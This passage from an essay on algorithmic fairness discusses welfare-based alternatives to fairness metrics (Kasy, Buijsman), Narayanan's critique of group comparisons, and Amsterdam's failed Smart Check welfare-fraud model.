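Calibration measures life chances no better than the other metrics do. A score that measured strength perfectly would also be calibrated in Williams's warrior society, where the poor are too undernourished to compete with the rich for places as warriors.

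### Measuring effects on welfare

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) proposes asking how unequal treatment affects people instead of whether it is justified. He imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to contribute most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives, so they may be less available outside regular hours. The company has accurately pursued its aim, and an economist testifies that it has not discriminated. He also imagines a university that admits students from under-represented minorities with lower predicted grades. An auditor calls this biased because it departs from the ranking by predicted grades. Kasy objects that this notion of fairness protects the decision maker's goals instead of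 the people at a disadvantage.

He supports this with a proof that an employer with nearly perfect profits will also nearly satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity. Demographic parity is an exception. When hiring a poor worker is exactly as bad as rejecting a good one, his limit on the gap in true positive rates simplifies to:

gap ≤ m × (1/a + 1/b)

Here m is the share of decisions that are mistaken, and a and b are the good workers in each group as shares of all applicants. In the hiring example, a is 600 of 2,000 and b is 300 of 2,000, so the part in brackets is 10. The employer's single threshold led to 390 mistakes, so m is 0.195 and the limit is 1.95. Since no gap can be larger than 1, the formula guarantees nothing here. It would guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points only if the employer made no more than 10 mistakes in 2,000 decisions.

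The proof therefore applies to employers who know almost exactly who will do well. With ordinary predictions, the most profitable rule can have very unequal error rates, and correcting them can greatly reduce profit. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' credit-score study kept only about 80% of its maximum profit under equalized odds. Kasy is right that equalized odds and predictive parity take the decision maker's target as given, but he goes too far in suggesting that they are just another form of the decision maker's interest in profit.

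In Kasy's alternative, an analyst estimates how well off each person would be with and without the favourable decision, then adds up the results, giving more weight to gains for people who have less. One simple way is to sum the square roots of people's incomes. By that measure, a raise from $30,000 to $40,000 counts over a third more than a raise from $60,000 to $70,000. Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal welfare, because they leave the original gap in place if one group starts out poorer. Group averages also don't show how unequal the members of each group are.

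Alex Chohlas-Wood, Sharad Goel and colleagues have developed a similar approach, using the example of a county that pays for rides so that defendants do not miss court dates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ride costs $10 for a group that lives near the courthouse and $40 for a group that lives far away, and every five rides prevent one missed date. A budget of $4,000 buys 400 rides for the nearby group, which prevents 80 missed dates. Giving each group the same number of rides buys 160 in total and prevents 32. Officials may still want to share the rides more equally, but they can now see how many more court dates would be missed and decide how many they are willing to accept.

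For decisions about goods other than jobs and education, Buijsman also considers welfare. Following Rawls's difference principle, he favours whichever rule leaves the worst-off group best off in absolute terms. He discusses a study in which researchers trained a model on American mortgage applications and then constrained it to reduce bias. Approvals for black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820. The total lent to them rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the overall false positive rate more than quadrupled, so many of the new borrowers may have been unable to repay. On Buijsman's view, the change was a success only if the good loans helped black borrowers more than the bad loans hurt them. Higher approval rates do not show this, and the study did not measure it.

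The main weakness of the welfare approach is that effects on welfare are hard to measure. Selection rates are available as soon as a bank has made its decisions, but the effects of a mortgage may take decades to appear. The analyst also has to decide whose welfare counts and how to measure it. Buijsman notes that in health care "the worst-off" could mean the sickest patients or the poorest people, and he prefers the second meaning. The problem is manageable when the effect appears quickly and is easy to record, as with the Swiss job centres that wanted to prevent a year of unemployment.

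Welfare is also not the same thing as opportunity. A rich society could give a generous income to a group it bars from every profession. Kasy allows for a broad measure of welfare that includes the options people actually have. But anyone who could measure those options could measure opportunity directly, and would not need the metrics to stand in for it.

### What institutions owe everyone

All these approaches compare people with one another, at least in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts them with complaints that need no comparison, and cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's point that what a person is due does not always depend on how others are treated. For example, a defendant is owed a fair hearing even if nobody else gets one.

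Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that comparisons between groups have crowded out complaints of this kind. He says that writing *Fairness and Machine Learning* with Barocas and Hardt was a long exercise in disillusionment. If ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, on the advice of a program that defendants could hardly challenge. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them before trial.

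His hiring example concerns whether the software works at all. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. The pymetrics study also lacked evidence on this point. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that it gave the same video a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If a tool like this were equally inaccurate for every group, it could pass the usual fairness tests. Applicants would still have to perform for software that may measure nothing relevant, and Narayanan notes that this happens mostly to people who apply for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres.

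Narayanan uses "category error" to mean that fairness is a property of a whole system of decisions, including the people who run it, so nobody can find it by examining the algorithm alone. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. An audit of the scores would not have predicted this, because the disparity arose from how judges responded to the scores, not from the scores being more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, while within each county the release of black and white defendants increased by similar amounts.

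Narayanan also doubts that experts can settle how much inequality is acceptable. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a neighbourhood where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Researchers could write a metric to support almost any view of how much Amazon should do about the country's history of segregation, but he thinks the public should decide that democratically.

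Narayanan argues convincingly for appeals, explanations and proof that a tool works, but comparisons between groups are still needed. An employer could explain every rejection, hear every appeal and use a well-tested exam, and still hire few people from badly schooled groups. Comparing groups also exposed some of the faults Narayanan cares about. His own examples include a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. Obermeyer and colleagues found the faulty target in the health-care program the same way. Narayanan still thinks unequal error rates can be a sign of discrimination, as long as nobody treats equal rates as the goal.

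### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam put many of these ideas into practice when it tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. The model, called Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that city staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The city had good reason to be careful because, as Narayanan recounts, an earlier Dutch scandal over automated accusations of benefit fraud had led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign in 2021.

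Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. They found that the city had left sex, age and nationality out of the model's inputs and had tested it for bias. The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall about equally on different groups. This goal is closely related to the false-positive half of equalized odds, where a "positive" is a person the model flags as suspicious. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the past cases used to train the model, which largely removed the gap in tests.

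The city then piloted the model on new applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project. The developers were trying to make the system fair, but equal error rates on old cases did not lead to equal error rates on new ones.

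The Participation Council, an advisory body that represents welfare recipients, opposed Smart Check. Its members were worried about discrimination, but they also objected to the project's premise of treating people who asked for help as possible cheats. Better tuning might have spread the wrongful investigations more evenly, but it could not have settled the council's question of whether the city should use an algorithm to look for suspects among its poorest residents.
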